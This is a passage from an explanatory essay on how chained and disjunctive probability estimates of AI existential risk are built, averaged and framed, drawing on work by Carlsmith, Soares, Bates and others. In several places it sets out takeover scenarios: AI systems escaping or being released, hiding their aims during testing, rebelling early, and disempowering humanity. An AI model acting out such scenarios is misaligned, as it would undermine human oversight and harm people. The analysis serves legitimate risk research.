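| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

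These averages multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiply the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarized them with an average of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7%. The 3% threshold mattered because the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose essay contest Bates entered, had put the risk at about 15% and would have considered 3% a major change.

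Most of the results are low because a high answer can't offset a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% divides the product by six, while changing one to 100% multiplies it by only 1.7.

The same pattern appears in the two-world numbers. Suppose each of the four steps still has a true chance of either 30% or 90%, but a separate coin toss for each step now decides which.

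| Steps with a 90% chance | How often this happens | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.8% |
| One | 25% | 2.4% |
| Two | 38% | 7.3% |
| Three | 25% | 22% |
| Four | 6% | 66% |

The median product is 7.3%, but the mean is 13%, and more than two-thirds of the products are below the mean. The 31% of cases with at least three high steps contribute about three-quarters of the mean.

### Which average to use

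The 13% is the same result as multiplying four steps at 60% each. When the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about the inputs spreads the results out without lowering their mean.

Bates's 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To average two probabilities this way, a forecaster converts them to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 49% this gives 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25%.

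Critics objected that decisions should be based on the ordinary mean. Suppose a bet pays $80 if it wins and costs $20 if it loses, and its chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bettor will win a quarter of such bets, for an average profit of $5 each. Someone who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and would turn the bet down. On this reasoning, the headline figure should be the mean of the 5,000 results, about 9.7%. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Bates's essay won a $25,000 third prize in that contest, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

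Bates replied that either average could be defended, but that the essay was about the distribution and no average could replace it. Suppose a bad electrician may have wired your house, in which case it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year instead of 1%. Finding out who did the wiring would be more sensible than insuring the house against some medium risk, because you would replace the wiring in one case and do almost nothing in the other. Bates similarly wanted funders to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low and to prepare a separate strategy for each case.

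This is a good reason to look at the distribution, but it doesn't support 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Before the owner finds out about the wiring, the chance of a fire is still the ordinary mean of the two possibilities. The comparison with aliens doesn't support 1.6% either. Ted Sanders, whose ten-step estimate was in the same contest, commented that the expected number of civilizations can be large even when there is a high chance of there being none. That can't happen in Bates's model, because its output is already a probability, not an expected number. Sandberg and colleagues got their 21% by taking the ordinary mean of the chance of an empty galaxy over all the values the factors might have. The same procedure applied to Bates's survey gives 9.7%.

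The survey is also a weak guide to how much further research could reveal. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on a future event that nobody can predict. Another might say the same because he thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible, and research could show which. The method treats these answers as identical, so the spread in its results measures only disagreement among respondents.

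Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, defended the geometric mean of odds in the same discussion. He argued that it has the best record for combining forecasts of complex events, and that one extreme forecaster can distort an ordinary mean. If nine experts put a risk near zero and a tenth puts it at 90%, the ordinary mean is about 9%. But his argument is about combining real people's overall forecasts, and most of Bates's 5,000 results are combinations that no respondent gave. Sevilla thought the core problem was that Bates had treated the steps as independent.

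### What shuffling the answers removes

Taking each step's probability from a different person removes any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their products are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Shuffling their answers produces mostly sets that mix 10% and 99%, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Murray and colleagues avoided this by using one expert's answers for each run.

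Bates's data allow a direct comparison:

| How the survey answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Shuffle the answers, then multiply | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The first two figures in the ordinary-mean column agree, as they should for independent draws. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore came from taking the geometric mean of odds on the questions in one case and on the final products in the other, not from uncertainty alone. Bates acknowledged changing the method partway through to show the effect of multiplying averages as Carlsmith and others had done.

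Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. Some of this difference could come from missing answers, but correlation should have exactly this effect. For two uncertain inputs, X and Y:

mean of XY = (mean of X × mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In the original two-world example, the covariance between any two steps is 0.09, so the chance that the first two both happen is 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%. That matches the running product in the earlier table. When all four steps depend on one coin toss instead of four separate ones, the mean of the product rises from 13% to 33%.

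Bates called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the question about alignment. Merging related steps to reduce their number from six to four made very low results less common but barely changed the 1.6% estimate. Bates concluded that correlation might have cut the estimate by about half, which seemed tolerable when the inputs were so uncertain. The estimate was more sensitive to extreme answers, and removing the lowest tenth raised it to about 7%.

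Respondents' answers can be correlated even if the steps themselves aren't linked. They may disagree about a hidden fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, in which case shuffling discards information. Or some may be more pessimistic than others about everything, in which case the pattern is partly a bias. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct. But for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right about AI, the appropriate total is 17.3%, and 1.6% is far too low.

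### Ways to handle correlation

The most direct remedy is to start with the hidden fact. The forecaster lists its possible values, works through the chain separately for each, and averages the totals according to how likely each value is. These numbers are invented:

| How hard alignment is | Chance of this | AI is misaligned | Developers release it | Humans can't regain control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
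| Easy | 50% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| Very hard | 20% | 95% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

The weighted average of the last column is 10.5%. Averaging each step over the three cases and then multiplying would give 5.1%. Splitting the cases also shows that the very hard case accounts for about three-quarters of the risk. The total depends heavily on how likely that case is. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from "easy" to "very hard" raises the total to 14.5%.

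This approach lets forecasters estimate each step in worlds where the difficulty of alignment is already specified, which is easier than judging what the earlier steps would reveal about it. But it removes only the correlation due to that one fact. Adding three possible speeds of AI progress would create nine cases and require 27 step probabilities, so forecasters should use this approach only for the one or two facts that affect the most steps.

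Merging steps that share a cause takes less work than estimating each one separately. In the two-world example, a forecaster could make a single estimate for the last three steps, given the first (the correct answer is 55%), instead of working out that they should be 75%, 84% and 88%. But a broad step can hide how much has to happen, as Carlsmith warned. Merging therefore works best when steps are nearly the same event or would fail for the same reason, like the two alignment steps that Harms wanted Adelstein to combine.

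Before choosing a probability for a step that remains separate, a forecaster can describe the world in which the earlier steps came true. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes that misaligned AI has already done more than $1 trillion of damage. A useful description would cover who deployed the systems, why tests missed the problem and how governments responded to the first incidents. The forecaster should write several descriptions, because the explanation makes a large difference. If one reckless company caused the damage, other developers and governments might contain it easily. If many companies' systems had hidden their aims during testing, the same amount of damage would be a much worse sign.

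Suppose the first explanation has a 60% chance of being right and leads to permanent disempowerment 20% of the time, while the second has a 40% chance and leads to it 70% of the time. The premise then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 40%, the number Carlsmith chose. New evidence about which explanation is more likely would change the premise's probability even if the forecaster learned nothing about humanity's ability to recover.

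## Conjunctive and disjunctive framings

A chain estimate usually lists the things that have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. A forecaster could instead list the things that have to happen for humanity to stay safe, and this choice can determine the resulting probability.

Suppose one forecaster names six conditions for catastrophe and gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Another forecaster names six conditions for safety and gives each a 70% chance in the same way. Safety then has a 12% chance, so catastrophe has an 88% chance. Both forecasters multiplied correctly and used the same probability for every condition.

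### Why rewording alone changes nothing

By De Morgan's law, if catastrophe requires all six conditions, humanity is safe whenever at least one fails. The first forecaster can rewrite the list as six ways of being safe, each with a 30% chance of working if the earlier ones haven't, and still get a 12% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith did this in the positive versions of his argument.

The second forecaster has written a different list rather than negating each step in the first. The opposite of "developers deploy a misaligned system" is "developers never deploy one", but a list of conditions for safety might contain "alignment turns out to be easy" or "governments respond competently".

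The two lists can't both be right if every item is given 70%. Someone who puts the risk at 12% must think safety is 88% likely, and six conditions for safety multiply to 88% only if they average about 98%. Few people would give "governments respond competently" a 98% chance. Either safety doesn't require that condition, or the risk is higher than 12%.

Soares described the general pattern in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, in which a forecaster who stays near 50% on every item will give a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ to whichever outcome needs all *n* items. With six items, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.6% if catastrophe needs all six, and 98.4% if avoiding it does. With three items, the figures are 12.5% and 87.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between 1.6% and 12.5%, and Soares worried that the form of the argument had produced it. The match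 is weak evidence of that, because Carlsmith gave his premises probabilities ranging from 40% to 95%, with reasons for each.

Soares found a similar effect in his own numbers. His quick estimates for the three-premise version had given 77%. For the six premises he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The shorter version drops only the incentives premise, which he gave 100%, so the two totals should have matched.

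### The case that survival needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's positive versions didn't reassure Soares, because catastrophe still required every condition to hold. Soares wanted forecasters to write a separate list of conditions for survival and reconcile the two results. For example, he supposed humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is pretty easy (75%), and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent (60%). Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

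Soares's fuller list has more than a dozen conditions. Some concern the state of the world. For example, there must be a way to use early, limited AI to stop anyone from building a destructive system, and a leading organization must know about it and have time to carry it out. Others concern research. People must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a finished system to study. The rest concern the organization itself, whose managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and whose staff must not leak the technology. Soares put the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%.

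He didn't give each condition a probability, but if fourteen conditions each had an 80% chance of holding, multiplying them would give humanity about a 4% chance of survival. He also recognized that multiplying separate guesses could make survival look too unlikely, because a civilization that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity handles AI competently, and that each of ten conditions would then have a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is at least about 6%, however unlikely they are if humanity is incompetent.

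For this reason, Soares said that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thought the response to Covid-19 was strong evidence that he was right. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that governments had reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage.

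Lifland argued for a similar change of framing by comparing AI to a strategy board game. Players try to reach a position from which they are likely to win, not just avoid disaster on the next turn. The equivalent for humanity is a lasting state in which nobody is likely to deploy a misaligned, power-seeking AI. Stopping one such system doesn't achieve that, because another developer can build one later.

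Lifland thought Carlsmith's wording led readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and to forget how many developers there might be. If a single developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten independent developers have a 40% chance of causing at least one. That chance would be lower if they all depended on the same solution to alignment, or if the first developer with a safe system used it to restrain the others. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%.

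### Carlsmith's answers and the demand for reasons

Carlsmith replied that some events need many separate things to happen, no matter how anyone describes them. His example was the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought a forecaster has to judge how many separate requirements an event really has, and that no rule favoring one framing can replace that judgment.

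In his view, the argument for an AI catastrophe has about three separate parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also thought his six premises covered a large share of the risk, because almost any story in which power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe includes enormous damage and the loss of human control.

He questioned whether survival needed all three of Soares's conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of alignment. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if all three conditions hold and has a 20% chance if any of them fails. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%, well above the 22.5% probability that all three hold.

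Carlsmith told Lifland that asking whether humanity reaches a good future was too broad for his report, since the answer also depends on misuse of aligned AI and on dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those were outside its scope but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Humanity would need to reach a lasting safe state to avoid catastrophe over the long term, but Carlsmith's question only runs to 2070, and humanity could get that far through luck or delay.

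Critics objected that Soares's longer list of things that must go right includes no argument that each one is necessary, so readers have to judge by intuition. One critic also thought the pandemic response was a poor guide to how the United States would handle a dangerous AI, because the Department of Defense would probably be involved, and the critic considered it much more competent than the agencies that dealt with Covid-19.

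Another critic pointed out that the list omits the chance that humans defeat the first rogue AI. If humans would win half the time, the risk would be halved even if every attempt at prevention failed. A defender of Soares replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, since AlphaGo Zero outdid 2,500 years of human thought about Go after playing itself for about 72 hours. That is a good reason to expect AI to outthink people in some fields, but an AI at war with humanity couldn't practice millions of times with almost no consequences, as a Go program can.

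### The same error in reverse

Listing alternative routes to disaster can inflate the estimated probability of catastrophe, just as listing required steps can deflate it. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go as low as 2% and gives each route 10% instead gets 65%. The error on each route is only 8 percentage points, but the total is more than three times the correct figure.

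One writer who described this reverse multiple-stage fallacy added that people seldom do the calculation. More often, the writer said, they call the case for catastrophe disjunctive and let listeners conclude that catastrophe must be probable. The risk can still be small when there are many routes to catastrophe, since a hundred independent routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to only about one in 10,000.

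Adding probabilities also requires that no two routes occur together. As Sotala noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), an AI could acquire power gradually and later find a way to become far more powerful, so two routes could both lead to the same takeover.

Shared causes can make the total probability of catastrophe far lower than the sum of the probabilities of each route. If ten routes have a 10% chance each, but all depend on the same hidden fact, so that either all of them happen or none do, the total is 10%. If no two can happen together, the total is 100%. A forecaster who calls the risk disjunctive therefore has to say how the routes are related, just as someone multiplying steps has to say how the steps are related.

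### Alternative routes within a scenario

Both framings are simplifications, and a model can combine them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objected that most discussion of AI risk followed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who focus on this story can miss others, and skeptics can fairly complain that it depends on many specific details being true.

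Sotala replaced the details with alternatives. For example, an AI wouldn't have to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous, because exceptional skill at hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough. It also wouldn't have to escape. Its owners might release it for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, or because they trusted it. Or it might officially remain an adviser whose advice nobody dared to ignore.

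Each complete scenario takes one option from each category. In one, companies and governments hand decisions to many AIs because it's profitable, until people depend on systems they can't control. In another, several weak AIs each rebel early, despite poor odds, because they expect a stronger rival to act first. The weak AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Sotala gave no probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of escaping, a 60% chance of being released by its owners, and a 10% chance of taking control while officially confined. If these are independent, it has a 71% chance of gaining freedom to act. Perfect containment would eliminate escape but lower the total only to 64%. Companies already give AI agents access to computers and the internet because customers want useful agents, so a forecaster who considers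 only escape will badly underestimate the probability of this step.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They describe four ways to avoid it:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
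- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that would try.

Humanity survives if any of these works, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. They worked through five sets of illustrative numbers:

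| Chance of success, if the ones above fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

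The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances for each way of surviving differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each way a 5% to 25% chance. They report a risk of destruction of roughly 24% to 81% for this person, but the lower figure should be 32%, because the chance that all four ways fail is at least 0.75⁴, or 0.316.

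They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the overall risk below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They argue that none of the four ways humanity could survive is reliable enough to justify the strong optimist's numbers. For example, they think a ban would be hard to maintain because any country that ignored it could gain an advantage.

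In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) notes that this approach reverses the usual starting point by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what could save us. The arithmetic changes less, because catastrophe still requires four failures. A forecaster who gives each failure a 50% probability gets a 6.25% probability of catastrophe, so moderate probabilities still produce a low total. Soares's list makes survival depend on every item, so moderate probabilities lower the chance of survival instead.

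The four chances also have to reflect how the safeguards are related. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that these relationships should lead someone with no reason to favor any outcome to put the risk higher than the model's initial estimate. For example, if a failure of alignment reduces the chance that oversight works from 50% to 30%, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 8.75%.

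Leonard Dung, a philosopher, objected that the list might leave out ways to survive. For example, many misaligned AIs might hold one another in check without humans overseeing any of them. He called the product of the four failure probabilities an upper bound on the risk, because it includes worlds where humanity survives in some other way. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because catastrophe could also happen in ways its premises don't cover. Dung proposed using both. If a forecaster's estimates for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 10% and their estimates that each survival story fails multiply to 25%, the risk should lie between the two. If the supposed lower bound comes out higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

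This comparison works only if both estimates cover the same outcome over compatible periods. It also can't correct bad probabilities, since a forecaster who is too pessimistic about every premise could get a "lower bound" above the true risk.

Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound, and were willing to add a fifth way to survive, in which many AIs restrain one another. If it has a 20% chance of working when the others fail, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. They doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much, and compared their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. There may be other reasons, but the obvious ones will usually cover most of the risk. The comparison assumes that we understand how humanity might survive advanced AI about as well as we understand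 why people miss parties.

### Early and late misalignment

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, combine two paths to catastrophe in one formula:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI that can outperform humans at every economically valuable task arrives within a chosen period, and *p*₂ is the chance that this AI, if it arrives, takes over humanity's important decisions. The third factor, *p*₃, is the chance that such an AI is misaligned from the start. The last factor, *p*₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals at first isn't corrigible, meaning that it won't correct those goals as circumstances change or keep them stable as it improves itself.

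The paths can't both happen because the AI is either misaligned at the start or it isn't, so their probabilities simply add. If all four factors are 50%, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The table works out both paths for four of the paper's sample sets:

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Misaligned at the start | Goes wrong later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
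| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.38% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match well-known people's overall estimates and warn against attributing the individual factors to those people.

Rearranging the formula gives *p*₁*p*₂[1 − (1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)]. Catastrophe requires the AI to arrive and take over, but after a takeover, survival requires it to be both aligned and corrigible. The model therefore uses the catastrophe framing for its first two steps and the survival framing for the rest.

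The effect of a safety measure therefore depends on which step it changes. In the second row, making every AI aligned at the start would lower the total only from 19.5% to 15%, because half of the AIs it fixed would go wrong later. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the total. But the formula covers only takeovers, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

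### A six-condition chain and its shortcuts

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a six-condition chain for one especially fast kind of catastrophe. Here "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks. The second and third conditions contain alternatives, since the AI can either already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. The probabilities in this table are invented:

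| Condition, given the ones above | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligent AI exists | 50% |
| 2–3. It already has enough knowledge (20%), or lacks it but learns fast (80% × 10%) | 28% |
| 4. It quickly turns knowledge into control over the world | 30% |
| 5. Its knowledge and control make it capable of catastrophe | 100% |
| 6. It quickly misuses that ability | 30% |

The product is 1.3%, and the AI already has enough knowledge in about 70% of those cases. A forecaster who assumed that the AI must first make new discoveries would leave out most of the risk.

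Luuk expects discovery to be slow when it requires physical experiments. In a simulation, an AI that always chose the best available experiment took 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one. This difference mostly reflects the simulation's assumptions that each physical test takes 100 times as long and that intelligence can't shorten a test. A skeptic of Luuk's argument would have to argue that a superintelligence could learn what it needs with far fewer or faster experiments.

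An AI can also skip the early steps in the chain. It may not need superintelligence if it has existing instructions for something dangerous and enough access to carry them out. An AI with enough control could also do great damage without much knowledge. If these two routes have independent chances of 2% and 3%, the total probability rises from 1.3% to 6.1%.

Luuk presents the six conditions as jointly sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but they aren't all necessary for a catastrophe of any kind. A takeover that lasts several years, for example, would fail the speed conditions. The 1.3% is therefore a lower bound on the total risk of an AI catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the total.

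### Choosing a framing

A forecaster can test a list of conditions by asking whether each item is truly required. For a list of routes, the question is whether the routes exhaust the ways the outcome could happen. These mistakes push the estimated risk in different directions:

| The list contains | Mistake | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for catastrophe | An item isn't required | Too low |
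| Conditions for survival | An item isn't required | Too high |
| Routes to catastrophe | A route is missing | Too low |
| Routes to survival | A route is missing | Too high |

It also helps to ask what happens if nobody acts. A parked car usually stays where it is, so it makes sense to list the causes of an accident. A plane in flight comes down unless someone keeps it up, so listing what a safe landing needs makes more sense.

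The default outcome may change partway through the chain. Powerful AI doesn't appear unless people build it, so the early steps are conditions for catastrophe. Once it exists, the default depends on how hard alignment is. Catastrophe still requires several further failures if ordinary training usually produces aligned systems, as Adelstein expects, but survival requires several successes if Soares is right that ordinary training usually fails. Calling either outcome the default is therefore a claim about alignment that needs its own evidence. People have already built capable agents, so more of the remaining disagreement is about the steps that follow powerful AI.

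A forecaster who can't decide between the framings can write both lists and try to reconcile them. In the 70% example, suppose the forecaster realizes that catastrophe would still have a 30% chance if one or more of its six conditions failed. The first estimate then rises from 12% to 38%. If humanity would also have a 40% chance of surviving when one or more of the six safety conditions failed, the second estimate falls from 88% to 53%. Most of the gap between the estimates came from treating optional items as required. To close the remaining 15 percentage points, the forecaster has to reconsider the individual probabilities.

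## How much decomposition changes the numbers people give

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, ran the closest thing to a test of how a chain of conditional steps affects estimates of AI risk. In September 2022 it asked 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give a probability for each of his six premises and for the whole argument. They worked alone at first, then could challenge one another's forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

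| Premise, given the ones above | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
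| Overall figure given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the first four premises, from May 2023, multiply to 10.4%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. They and Carlsmith disagree almost entirely about what would happen after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's probabilities for the last two premises multiply to 38%, and the superforecasters' multiply to 2%.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

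The May medians multiply to 0.2%, but the group's median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, because a group's medians don't have to multiply to its median total even if every member multiplies correctly.

Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a different result from taking the median of the forecasters' totals. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step chain. The first gives both steps 10%, the second gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives them 90% and 10%. Their totals are 1%, 9% and 9%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. If the first forecaster had given both steps 90%, the step medians would multiply to 81%, and the median total would still be 9%.

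In September 2022 the product of the superforecasters' medians was three times their median total, the same gap found earlier among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. By May 2023 the product had fallen by about three-quarters and the median total had more than tripled, which left the product below the total. New people had joined by then, and some forecasters may have revised a premise without revising their total. We can't tell from the medians whether the reversal came from these changes or from a bias.

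The superforecasters also answered a question with fewer steps. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it causes human extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of their medians for Carlsmith's premises.

But this question covers an extra 130 years, and it doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. It is also about AGI, which the group thought only half as likely by 2070 as Carlsmith's APS systems. The later deadline could explain the gap by itself. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050 and the 6% risk accumulates evenly over the next 150 years. Only 0.8 points of that risk fall before 2070, and multiplying by 40% gives 0.3%. If instead most of the risk comes in the first two decades, most of the 2.4% falls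 before 2070, and the answers conflict.

### Each person's total against their own product

Comparing each person's total with the product of their own premises avoids the problem with medians. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes in full a survey question about whether the superforecasters got a different answer by multiplying their premises than by estimating the same catastrophe directly, and in which direction. The question began with an explanation of why a chain of premises might lower the numbers, which could have encouraged people to report that it had.

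The public spreadsheet of results has no column for the answers. It does list each superforecaster's premises beside their overall figure, and a similar spreadsheet covers the twelve earlier reviewers, so anyone can do the multiplication:

| Overall view compared with the person's own product | Superforecasters | Earlier reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3 | 3 |
| About the same | 13 | 8 |
| Lower | 1 | 0 |
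| Missing or ambiguous numbers | 4 | 1 |

Six people gave a total above the product of their step probabilities, and one gave a total below it. The 21 matching totals are weak evidence that the chain had no effect, because many of those people probably got their total by multiplying. The earlier reviewers' questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for a total only after all six premises, and just after showing them Carlsmith's own numbers. Garfinkel replied that his answers "imply a probability of .4%", so he calculated his total from the premises instead of estimating it separately.

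Garfinkel counts as "higher" because he later commented that he was surprised by how small the 0.4% was and would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, about five times as much. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downwards even if the argument does need all of them. The other two reviewers in that row, Kokotajlo and Soares, were already worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so their distrust of the product is less informative than his. Garfinkel was more optimistic than Carlsmith and had no obvious reason to want a higher number.

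The two superforecasters with the largest gaps may have made a different mistake, by ignoring the conditions. One gave premises 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 7%, 5% and 6%, and the whole argument 5%. The six premises multiply to 0.007%, about 1/700 of the stated total. The last three probabilities look like estimates of roughly the same catastrophe as seen from today, when each should have assumed that the earlier premises were true. The other superforecaster gave 15% both to disempowerment and to the whole argument, although the premises multiply to 0.4%. If these two forecasters did ignore the conditions, their products are far too low, for the first reason Yudkowsky gave.

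The remaining gaps are modest. One superforecaster gave a total of 5%, while their premises multiply to 2.8%. The only one whose total was lower than the product gave 12%, compared with a product of 16%.

In Bates's survey, multiplying respondents' answers about the conditional steps also gave a lower probability than their average direct estimate, under every method of averaging. But the same people answered both kinds of question, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

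### When a step is harder to judge than the whole

Garfinkel also objected to where Carlsmith had divided the argument. He found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately because he didn't know what form a trillion dollars of damage would take. It could be a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, wrecked infrastructure or costly political unrest, and the likelihood that humanity was about to lose control would differ in each case. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of disempowerment directly.

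He had given the two premises 50% and 30%, which implies a 15% chance of disempowerment if the first three premises are true. We don't know what number he would have given if he had estimated that chance directly. Carlsmith agreed that the step was ambiguous, and added that AI systems could outgrow human institutions without doing any damage, for example by running a successful economy of their own and expanding into space first.

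In the discussion below the reviews, one commenter merged the last three premises because splitting them didn't help, and pointed out that giving a step 100% has the same effect on the total as leaving it out. An author can always add another condition, such as the universe still existing. If modesty keeps forecasters from going above 99% on any of these, ten of them cut the total by about a tenth, even though nobody would mention them in a direct estimate. High probabilities in a chain should therefore need less defense than very low ones.

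### Missing branches in a fault tree

Psychologists have tested the effect of lists with more people and better controls, though on far more ordinary questions. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch would account for. One group of 93 people saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three branches removed. Every tree ended with a branch for "all other problems".

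| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

People who saw the first shortened tree should have counted the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism under "all other problems". Based on the first group's answers, that branch should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. In the second shortened tree, it should have reached 61% but reached only 23%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches still shown.

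Expertise helped only partly. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience gave the catch-all category 22% when it should have been 44%, even though they surely knew about omitted causes such as ignition problems.

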